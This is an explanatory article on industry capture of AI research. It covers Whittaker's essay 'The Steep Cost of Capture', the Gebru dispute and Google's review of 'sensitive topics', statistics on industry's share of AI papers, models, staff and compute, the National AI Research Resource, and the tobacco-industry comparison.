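# Industry capture of AI research: Whittaker's "The Steep Cost of Capture" and the evidence since

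## What did Whittaker mean by the capture of AI research?

Industry capture of artificial intelligence (AI) research is the idea that a few technology companies control so much of what the research requires, mainly computing power (compute), data, skilled staff and money, that universities and other public institutions have come to serve those companies' interests. The idea matters most for work on the harms of AI, because the companies that sell AI systems also employ, fund or equip many of the people who would study those harms. Some scholars have measured industry's share of the field, and others have compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's.

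Much of the debate goes back to Meredith Whittaker's *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021), a six-page essay in *Interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Whittaker studied literature and critical theory and joined Google in 2006 (Strobl, *Meredith Whittaker*, 2026). She later co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and is now president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

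Capture here means that an institution meant to serve the public, such as a university or a regulator, comes to serve the industry it studies or oversees. But people use the word for several different things. If a university group can train its models only with computing credits from a cloud company, that is resource dependence, even if the company never asks for anything in return. If the group then drops a project on small models because the credits suit large ones, that is agenda influence. The company has affected which questions the group studies, though every answer may still be sound. If the group later leaves an embarrassing error rate out of a paper to keep its credits, that is outcome bias, an effect on the results or conclusions that a study reports. Dependence makes the other two easier but doesn't prove that either has happened. Much of the disagreement about capture comes from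 treating evidence for one as evidence for all three.

### The argument of the essay

Whittaker starts by arguing that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute concentrated in a few large corporations, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, a summary of the essay, traces her account from 2012, when an image-recognition program called AlexNet won a major contest, to 2020, when a US government commission on AI and national security called for "democratizing" access to AI research. Whittaker noted that technology executives populated the commission.

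If progress comes from scale, universities need scale to take part, and the companies have it. Whittaker wrote in a social media thread that academics can either pay the retail price for compute, which none of them can afford for the largest models, or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a company through a joint appointment or a job. The essay also covers other ties, such as company-sponsored doctoral programs, company offices on campus, and a partnership between Amazon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main US funder of basic research, on what "fairness" in AI means. Whittaker also criticized Stanford University for opening a center for research on "foundation models". She took the phrase to be a new name for large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own text and had by then attracted a lot of criticism.

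In long passages of the essay that Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, posted to a mailing list, Whittaker says that companies use their position to punish dissent, denigrate research they find threatening, and neutralize criticism by "funding and elevating their weakest critics". Her examples include AI ethics institutions and coalitions that take the industry's present form as given and discuss its governance in the abstract, and the "AI bias bounty", which rewards people for finding discriminatory behavior in a system. She objects that such schemes treat discrimination as a software bug, which leaves elite engineers to decide what counts as bias and shuts out scholars who study racial and economic power but have no training in computer science.

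This is the hardest part of the essay to test. A company that funds a mild critic may want to crowd out a harsh one, or it may simply agree with the mild one, and the grant looks the same either way. Testing it would require a measure of how strong a critic's arguments are that doesn't depend on how much the companies dislike them.

The last step in the argument is that policymakers and the communities that live with AI systems don't learn about the costs of AI when they most need to. Shah (2025), in a blog post also titled *The steep cost of capture*, describes a loop in the argument: researchers who depend on industry still look impartial, and their support helps the companies win government money for AI, most of which returns to the companies.

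Whittaker's wording is more careful than some retellings. She calls the companies "startlingly well positioned" to shape what people know about AI, which is a claim about what they could do. To argue that they actually do it, she uses cases from the Cold War and from Google.

### The Cold War comparison

Whittaker compares the tech industry's capture of AI research to the influence of the US military, which paid for much of American science during the Cold War. In her account, that influence shaped academic knowledge, and people who dissented were punished.

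On this shaping, Whittaker cites Seymour Melman's *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970). Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, argued that the Defense Department had in effect become the head office of the firms that depended on its contracts, able to direct them without owning them. This is resource dependence on a single buyer rather than on a handful of suppliers. Her reference list also includes a 1988 article on the militarization of American higher education, which is closer to her own subject.

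On the punishment, she cites a *Washington Post* report of April 1992 that the Army had accused Aldric Saucier, a critic of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), of falsifying his credentials. SDI, or "Star Wars", was the program that President Reagan announced in 1983 to defend the United States against nuclear missiles. Saucier, a Defense Department scientist, said that SDI had spent about $800 million on worthless studies and that "Brilliant Pebbles", a planned constellation of interceptors in space, would not work. In February 1992 the Army dismissed him for "unacceptable performance", Deseret News reported. Pentagon reviewers had harshly criticized his paper on tracking missiles, but scientists whom the Federation of American Scientists contacted thought it at least as acceptable as many other SDI studies they had seen. According to Bangor Daily News, Saucier received the notice after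 returning from a meeting with the staff of a congressional subcommittee that was investigating his allegations, and the Army then suspended the firing while its secretary reviewed it.

The case shows that an institution that controls a scientist's job can answer his criticism by attacking his competence, but it shows little more. Even here, the Army's motive is disputed, since it said Saucier's work was poor. Saucier was also a government employee, not a university researcher. And a few cases chosen because they are alarming can't show how often this happens in AI, where a researcher who falls out with one company can at least try another.

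A better parallel may be influence through private ties, which didn't require punishing anyone. J. Nathan Matias, whose call for industry-independent research Whittaker cites, returned to the comparison in *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026), a review of the historian Benjamin Wilson's book of the same name. In Wilson's account, experts at universities and think tanks advised the government and publicly argued for arms control while privately working for weapons makers. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin became models of the independent nuclear scientist while both held contracts with weapons makers. Matias sees the same pattern in scientists who keep their technology investments and consulting secret, though he says he is not a historian and acknowledges that independent researchers like himself are also arguing for money.

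### Google in 2020

There is also evidence from AI itself. On December 2, 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out. The conflict was over "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models that she had written with Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington.

MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes a draft that Gebru co-wrote while working at Google. The draft warned that large language models use a great deal of energy and money, that their training text is too vast for anyone to check for racist and sexist material, and that their fluent output makes it easy to fool people. It also warned of "misdirected research effort", because companies can make money from models that manipulate language more accurately,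 so less work goes into systems that might understand it or that do well with small, carefully chosen data. This last warning is a claim that industry influences the research agenda.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, gave the company's account in an email that Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean said that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers. He said the reviewers then found that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the name of everyone he had consulted, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Fortune (2020) reported that Gebru and members of her team disputed Google's position.

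Gebru described the review in her email, which Platformer printed above Dean's. She had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. For two months, she wrote, the policy staff only asked for updates. Then a senior manager told her to retract the paper within about a week. She learned that her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document but could not say who had written them.

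These accounts conflict less than one might expect, because a team can give the policy staff early notice and still miss the deadline for formal review. They leave open why Google wanted the paper withdrawn, and the details on that question are awkward for the company. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. MIT Technology Review found that the draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the work on efficiency and bias, though its authors thought that work insufficient. As with Saucier, the employer objected to the quality of a paper that outside experts thought respectable, which doesn't establish whether the objection was sincere or a pretext.

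A conference published the paper in 2021, so Google did not keep the argument from the public. The published version names four authors, though the magazine had counted six. Bender, who had tenure, gave the draft to a journalist and spoke on the record, but she asked the magazine not to name the Google coauthors for fear of repercussions. This difference is a small example of the protection an academic post can give.

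Later that month, Reuters described internal Google documents in a story that Insurance Journal ran as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Google had introduced an extra review for papers on "sensitive topics", including the oil industry, China, location data, content recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting on some of these subjects. In at least three cases, officials asked authors not to cast Google's technology in a negative light.

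One of the papers was about recommendation systems like YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that they need not hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarization. The published version dropped a mention of YouTube and said the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". In another paper, according to a single source, authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at the reviewers' request. A third group found that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, the group published that finding but removed a discussion of how reproducing such material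 might break copyright or European privacy law. Google declined to comment on the story.

This is better evidence than the Gebru dispute, because we can compare the text before and after without guessing at motives. The recommendation paper is a fairly clear case of outcome bias, at least in its stated conclusions. The edits to the paper on training data kept the result but removed its legal meaning. These cases don't show how common such edits were. Dean put the year's output at more than 200 papers on responsible AI, but the three cases are only those that reached two reporters, so dividing three by 200 gives no useful rate.

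The researchers in the 2020 cases all worked for Google. A company that edits its employees' papers is using an employer's ordinary power, and its laboratory was never meant to serve the public. Strictly speaking, then, the cases show how a company treats unwelcome findings where it has full control, not the capture of a university. The larger the share of AI research that companies do themselves, the more these cases matter to public knowledge.

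### Were the advances scientific breakthroughs?

AlexNet is a natural test of the essay's opening claim. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They trained a neural network with 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on about 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two consumer gaming graphics cards (GTX 580s) with three gigabytes of memory each. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a version of the model failed to include the right label among its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

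Technique accounts for some of this. The network used a simpler rule for the output of each artificial neuron, max(0, x), in place of the usual S-shaped curve. In a test on a smaller network, this rule reached the same training error six times faster. Training also used "dropout", which switches off each neuron in certain layers with probability one half at every step, so that neurons cannot rely on particular partners. Without dropout, the network substantially overfitted, meaning that it learned its training images too closely to do well on new ones. Neither idea was entirely new, and the general design, the convolutional network, was older still. According to the paper, better results would come simply from waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets.

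That sentence could have come from Whittaker, and the paper supports her on the role of scale, but not on who held the resources. The researchers worked at a university and used two gaming cards for the compute. The photographs came from the web, and people labeled them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a corporate marketplace for small paid tasks that academics could use. A later version of the argument fits these facts better. In the AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power*, which cites Whittaker's essay, the technology giants see around 2012 that more data and compute can get large gains from existing algorithms, and they move quickly to extend their advantage and hire the talent. In this account, AlexNet set off the concentration rather than resulting from it.

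The transformer, the network design behind later language models, presents the opposite problem. Google researchers invented it in 2017, and Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 all use it. It was a new technique by any ordinary standard, so it seems to contradict "no breakthroughs" even though it fits "in corporate hands".

Shah objects on different grounds, citing the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods that exploit more computation have in the long run beaten methods that build in human knowledge. On that view, the discovery that old algorithms keep improving with scale was valuable in itself, and the companies did more than rebrand them. Whether that counts as a scientific breakthrough is partly a matter of taste. Whittaker's conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, because universities that can't afford to train the leading models rely on the companies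 whether the ideas in those models are old or new.

His other objection is stronger. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral built leading language models without being old technology giants or having decades of proprietary data, so the resources were less concentrated than the essay suggests. Shah grants that researchers still need industry's goodwill. But more companies might now offer it, so researchers should depend less on any one of them, unless all the companies dislike the same findings.

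### Remedies and later work

In the passages that Casilli posted, Whittaker's first remedy is for scholars, advocates and policymakers to name capture openly and to describe in their work the conditions that produced it and the compromises they made. She expects this to be uncomfortable because academic prestige depends on staying on good terms with colleagues, many of whom work in industry. She also wants academics and technology workers to organize so that they can protect one another from retaliation.

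Openness alone may not do much. Drawing on Wilson's history, Matias warns that conflict-of-interest policies ended up shielding Cold War insiders from accountability. He would rather see stable jobs in government, universities, nonprofits and auditing firms for people who test AI systems independently. In 2021, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford and other foundations. Biometric Update reported that she planned to turn to other philanthropies if the institute's research antagonized a funder. The institute still depends on donors, though they have less of a stake than companies in how AI systems perform.

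Whittaker opposed the National AI Research Resource, the main American plan to relieve the shortage of compute by giving academics computing power and government datasets. *Democratize AI?* (2021), a submission by the AI Now Institute and the Data & Society Research Institute, argued that the only plausible way to build the resource in the short to medium term was to license infrastructure from the large tech companies. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Whittaker called the plan "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" and pointed out that even the CIA rents its AI infrastructure from Amazon. The submission also raised privacy risks in the use of government data. The two groups wanted the NSF instead to fund neglected fields, scholarships and public forums, stop letting companies co-fund its AI institutes, and support audits of corporate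 systems.

The plan's supporters largely shared her diagnosis. The official task force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, and Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) said the plan was needed because access to compute was too often limited to large technology companies. When the NSF announced a pilot in early 2024, critics were still making the subsidy argument, as Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024) shows. Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of capture. Renting from Amazon with public money does not reduce the companies' control of infrastructure. It could still protect an individual researcher if a public agency decides who gets access and the company cannot withdraw it over an unwelcome paper.

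Whittaker extended the argument to "open" AI in a 2024 *Nature* paper with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West. Developers of "open" models release some of the components for others to use. The three authors granted that openness allows some outside scrutiny and lets people adapt and build on existing models, but argued that it does not by itself change the concentration of power, because a few companies still control the data, labor, software frameworks and compute. A university research group can therefore study and modify a free model but still can't train a comparable one from scratch.

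Her more recent warnings, as Signal's president, have mostly been about users' privacy. In November 2025 she warned that AI agents, which act on a person's behalf across their apps and accounts, are a threat to secure messaging (Nolan, 2025, *Signal’s president warns AI agents are an existential threat*). In June 2026 she described agents such as Microsoft's Copilot as a backdoor to private data (Constantin, 2026, *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*).

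## How far does industry dominate AI research?

Whittaker argued mostly from cases. Two years later, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson provided figures on the same concern in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), a short policy article in *Science*. They examined the inputs to AI research (data, skilled people and compute) and its outputs (papers, models, and scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models). Their figures describe the field roughly as it was before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

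| Measure | What the authors counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PhDs | Share of AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Faculty | AI research faculty whom companies hired away from US universities | set at 1 (2006) | 8 |
| Image models | Average size of industry's image-recognition models compared with academic ones | – | 29 times larger (2021) |
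| Conference papers | Share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest models | Industry's share of the ten largest AI models, as a three-year average | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks | Share of the time that industry, alone or with a university, had the best model on 20 benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

Almost 70% of new AI PhDs going to industry is high for a science. In the life sciences, companies took roughly 30% to 40% over the same period, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, a follow-up to the article. The eightfold faculty figure is harder to interpret because the chart behind it gives no head count, so the actual number may still be small. The 62% benchmark figure depends on the starting year, because it averages over a period when industry's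 position was already changing fast. In 2013, industry had the leading model only 26% of the time.

Academics appear to lack computing power, at least in Canada, though they may also use smaller models because they ask different questions. The three researchers cited data from Canada's public research computing platform, where academic demand for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used in AI, had grown 25-fold since 2013. In recent years the platform could meet only 20% of that demand.

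### What the definitions do

The 38% is the share of papers in which a company had some part, not the share that companies wrote. Under the rule in the table, a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer is an industry paper, and so is a paper by a doctoral student who lists the company where she spent the summer.

In research on language processing, far more papers have at least one industry author than have only industry authors. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) covers papers from the main conferences, workshops and journals in the field's online archive. It identifies industry affiliations by searching for corporate abbreviations such as "Ltd" and "GmbH" and for brand names such as Meta and Uber, and counts universities, research institutes and nonprofits as non-industry. Of 58,687 papers, 16,226 (27.65%) had at least one industry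 author, but only 1,574 (2.68%) had industry authors alone. About nine in ten industry papers were therefore collaborations with non-industry authors. If we also credited universities, research institutes and nonprofits with every paper that had at least one of their authors, their share would be about 97%.

Ahmed and his coauthors reported that other definitions of an industry paper gave substantially similar results. The trend may well be similar under each definition, but industry's share of papers clearly depends on which one is used.

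Industry's measured share also depends on which publications are counted. Industry authors appeared on 35% of the papers at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, two of the field's top conferences, but on only 18% of workshop papers. A study of leading conferences, like the one in *Science*, will therefore find a larger industry share than a study of all publications. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which counts more broadly, attributes 11.5% of English-language AI publications in 2024 to industry and 68.1% to academia. The leading conferences probably matter more to the direction of the field, but the broader count shows that most people who publish on AI don't work for a company.

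In language processing, the yearly share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022, and was still above a third in 2024, so it hasn't climbed steadily either.

Bosten and Kleinberg call each of these industry affiliations a conflict of interest, by which they mean a tie that could make a researcher's judgment less reliable, whether or not it does. They did not test whether papers with such ties differed from others in their topics or conclusions. They propose only that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these conferences, require authors to declare such ties when they submit a paper, as journals commonly do.

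Ahmed and his coauthors used a model's number of parameters as a rough substitute for compute, because it is one of the main factors in how much compute a model needs and earlier research had found a strong relationship between the two. Training compute is about k × N × D, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of examples the model processes, and k depends on the design. If a company and a university train on the same photographs for the same number of passes, a model 29 times larger needs very roughly 29 times the compute. If the company also uses twice as many photographs, it needs roughly 58 times the compute. Since 29 is a ratio of averages, a few enormous models could account for much of the gap.

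A more direct comparison gives a smaller number. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) collected the hardware reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with an industry author used hardware about five times more powerful than academic teams did. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, while others had about the same equipment as a university group. The two figures can both be right, because the hardware study compared the speed of machines, not how long teams ran them, and covered every topic, not only images. Thompson worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

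The comparison of spending is the weakest part of the *Science* article. The article compares the more than $340 billion that companies spent on AI worldwide in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US government agencies outside defense allocated to it, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. But the company figure is global and includes a great deal of spending that no university would call research, while the government figure covers only part of one government and omits the military, which also funds AI research. The article also cites an estimate of private and public investment within the European Union, where the split was 67% to 33%, or about two to one. The most informative comparison may be that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about as much on a single laboratory, DeepMind, in 2019 as those US agencies allocated to AI in 2021.

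Industry leads in building large models even when joint work is counted separately. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 650 notable models and defined "large-scale" models as those in the top quarter for compute among models of their time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams from industry alone produced around 81% in 2022. The main exceptions were in China, where government-sponsored laboratories gave researchers unusual amounts of money and compute.

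### Models, staff and compute in 2026

In the newest count, Stanford HAI found 95 notable AI models from 2025, using a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Companies alone made 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together made five, and academia alone made one. Counting the joint models as industry's, as the *Science* article would, raises industry's share only to 97%, so the treatment of joint work matters much less for models than for papers.

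Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for being highly cited, so the database doesn't include every model. It favors the kind of work that needs the most compute. Still, a university that made an important general-purpose model would have a good chance of being included. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) contributed the most models.

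Industry appears to be producing fewer of the most-cited papers. Stanford HAI credited it with 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. The drop is partly another effect of definitions, because joint papers with universities have their own category. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so at least one of those must have been counted outside the industry category. Recent papers have also had less time to collect citations. Companies may also be publishing less of what they know, in which case their share of the literature could fall even as they hold more of the field's knowledge.

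Companies disclose less about their models. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts for several of their most compute-intensive systems, so nobody can properly extend the *Science* article's series on the ten largest models. Researchers now estimate training compute instead, and industry's models have the highest estimates there too.

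Model size has become a poorer guide to ability. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has about 32 billion parameters. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many, yet Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks. That may be generous, since a chart in the same report shows a model from the Olmo 3 family scoring 78.1% on a high-school mathematics contest, against 92.7% for Grok 4. Still, the gap in scores is much smaller than the difference in size would suggest, and careful selection of training data made up for much of the missing scale.

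Hiring is less one-sided. According to Stanford HAI, 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024 and 145 went to academia. Industry took 65% of those who went to companies, universities or government, compared with 77% in 2022 and 70% in 2020. (The 2024 share is 62.75% if the total includes people who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work.) Industry's share fell after 2022 because the number going to academia rose from 79 to 145, while the number going to industry barely changed, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from academia.

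That may be premature. Their figures come from the annual survey of the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, and its latest results extend a year further. The survey covers all computing PhDs, not just those in AI. Among US graduates whose jobs were known, industry's share fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1% to 33.1% between 2024 and 2025. AI and machine learning are the most common specialties, so industry's share of AI PhDs may have risen again too. Departments did not know what had become of 578 of the 2,093 people who earned US doctorates in 2025, which is enough to make small changes doubtful. The survey also covers only first jobs, so it can't show how many professors leave later, which is what the eightfold figure was about.

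The world's AI computing capacity has grown so fast that a fixed public investment soon looks small. Stanford HAI estimates that capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and finds that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a public cluster that gets no new chips loses about 70% of its share of world capacity every year.

The main American response is the National AI Research Resource, which Whittaker opposed as a subsidy to the companies. Its pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but the program is now becoming permanent, Government Executive (2026) reported. The pilot served more than 400 research teams with support from 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners, according to *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, a notice on CPS-VO, a website for engineering researchers. In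 September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations center for the program, the supercomputer center announced (Bruch, 2026).

That is $7 million a year, whereas the official task force asked Congress for more than $400 million a year. The two sums are for different things, since the NSF says the new center's job is to coordinate the organizations that provide resources and to run the portal researchers use to reach them. The award makes the program more durable, but it doesn't by itself buy much compute. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the private partners, so some of the help still comes from companies whose products a researcher might want to criticize.

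### Enough capacity to audit

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson did not want to push industry out of AI research. They credited companies with better products, lower costs and machine translation that helps international trade. They also noted that companies give other researchers free software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which many academics use to build their models, and free pretrained models, such as Meta's OPT. Academics do use these resources. Besiroglu and colleagues found that 65 papers at NeurIPS in 2021, about 3% of the total, studied or experimented with Google's BERT and its close relatives.

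They worried about cases where profit and the public interest diverge. In many fields universities do the basic research and companies apply it, so a company's lead in products doesn't affect the science. In AI, basic and applied research overlap. Google's transformer, for example, was an advance in basic research that companies used almost immediately in commercial models. Companies that lead in applications can therefore also steer basic research.

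For this reason the authors wanted universities and other public-interest researchers to have enough capacity to audit company models or build alternatives, and set no target for academia's share of papers or models. Based on the inputs they had measured, they proposed public computing platforms, public datasets (especially where there is no immediate commercial interest), and money to keep leading researchers in universities, modelled on the Canada Research Chairs. They suggested that smaller countries pool their resources. The Brookings follow-up adds easier immigration for AI researchers, a more diverse workforce, and resources and access for outside auditors. It also discloses that the MIT project behind the work has grants from Microsoft, IBM and Accenture, alongside public and charitable funders. The company grants are a conflict of interest in the sense used above, though these authors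 argued for more checks on industry.

None of the measures in the *Science* article directly shows whether this aim is being met. Academia's share of papers, for example, does not show whether academics can examine and audit the leading models. The article's own example of a successful audit is a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini, then an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft. They documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems without needing to build a rival system. Because Gebru was at Microsoft, the study would also count as an industry paper under the article's definition.

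Building an alternative takes compute and staff. Only one academic model made the 2025 list, which suggests that universities can't do much of this alone, though the Olmo models show that a nonprofit can come fairly close. Auditing takes access above all. In 2025, developers most often released notable models through an application programming interface (API), which lets outsiders send a model questions and read its answers. Outsiders can find many kinds of bias this way, but they can't study how the model works inside, what its developers trained it on, or how they monitor it.

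The extra access can change what outside reviewers conclude. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models acting on aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

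An academic with only the public version could not have reached that last judgment, however much compute the university owned. Even with access, METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Auditors therefore also need better methods, and public money could support research on them.

On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitment is voluntary and does not include Alibaba, the third-largest source of notable models in 2025. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

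Hired auditors may see more than any professor could. But they don't provide the public capacity that Ahmed and his coauthors had in mind, because an auditor who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to go easy on it. Whether the arrangement works will depend a good deal on who chooses the auditors and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

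## Does the comparison with the tobacco industry hold?

Critics often accuse AI companies of using the tobacco industry's tactics. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) make the sustained case for this comparison in *The Grey Hoodie Project*. Mohamed Abdalla was then a doctoral student in machine learning at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa was at Harvard Medical School. Their title replaces the lab coat of Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry program to recruit scientists, with a programmer's hoodie. In the abstract of her essay, Whittaker instead cites the US military of the Cold War as a precedent, and the *Science* article likens AI to pharmaceutical research, in which companies neglect the needs of poorer countries.

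### What the tobacco companies did

In 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for Americans, ran "Cancer by the carton", an article on studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. The tobacco companies privately accepted those findings, but their public response in 1954 was "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers that reached an estimated 43 million readers. In it they promised to put people's health above every other business consideration.

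John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm behind the campaign, persuaded the companies' chief executives that it was better to support science than to shun it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Together they set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers, but most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers, not scientists, usually chose the projects. They refused proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

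Outsiders know this because they have read the companies' files, the first large batch of which came from a leak, not a court. In 1994 someone sent confidential papers from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, who opposed the industry. He deposited them in the university library. The tobacco companies sued and lost, as a medical librarian recounts in *The move to open*. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (Bero, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) examined the lawyers' role using papers from an anonymous source, Congress and a former officer of British American Tobacco.

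Lawsuits then made many more documents public. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China*, a 1998 settlement with Minnesota made the companies release millions of pages, and an agreement with 46 states made them put the documents online and keep adding to them until 2010. The 46-state agreement also dissolved the council, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes.

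### Four goals

Abdalla and Abdalla used research on the tobacco industry to identify four goals that a company can pursue by funding universities, and they looked for each goal in the technology industry. They defined "Big Tech" as 14 companies: Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI.

One goal is to look socially responsible. At a 1990 trial in Mississippi over the harm done by cigarettes, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the tobacco council had supported. The brothers compare the council to the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to study AI's influence on society. Access Now, a human rights organization, left in 2020 because it did not find that the partnership had changed its corporate members' attitudes. Terah Lyons,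 the partnership's director, told VentureBeat that changing large companies takes time. The match is loose because the tobacco council handed out research grants, while the complaint about the partnership is that respected nonprofits lent the companies their good names.

Funders may also want a say in what universities do. Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The brothers' example from technology is the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI center that gets about a third of its money from industry and has largely kept quiet about ethical issues its funders cause. They concede that the money may not be the reason. This makes the institute's example weaker evidence of pressure than Imperial Tobacco's withdrawal.

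The comparison also covers which questions scientists choose to study. The tobacco council moved money from the effects of smoking to the basic science of cancer. The brothers compare this with Google's 2020 instruction to its researchers to strike a positive tone. They suggest that company grants to professors may go through a similar clearance, but they had no evidence of this.

The last goal is to find sympathetic academics who can help in policy fights. Philip Morris searched Europe for scientists without tobacco ties who might testify against rules on secondhand smoke. A former member of Google's policy and public relations staff described deliberately using a professor to influence policy, which the company had denied doing. A stronger example surfaced in October 2020, soon after the brothers posted their first version. Williams (2021) reported in *The paper has been very divisive*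 that a leaked document showed Google planned to use "academic allies" against European plans for more competition in digital advertising. This is the closest of the four matches because a document records the company's intentions. It is evidence of lobbying through academics, but not of any change to their research.

### How many professors have taken the money?

The brothers also looked up every tenure-track research professor of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They used the professors' web pages and CVs to record whether each had ever won a grant or award from a company on their list. They counted a professor as working on ethics if he or she had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020.

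| Group | Professors | Funding known | Had Big Tech money | Share of those known | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
| Ethics of AI | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The paper's best-known finding is that 58% of AI ethics faculty look to Big Tech for money, based on 19 of the 33 whose funding the brothers could establish. If none of the other 16 had such money, the true share was 39%, and if all of them did, it was 71%. The 58% is probably too high, because one Google award on a sparse web page is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires something like a full CV. But some professors may have left awards off their CVs, which would lower the figure.

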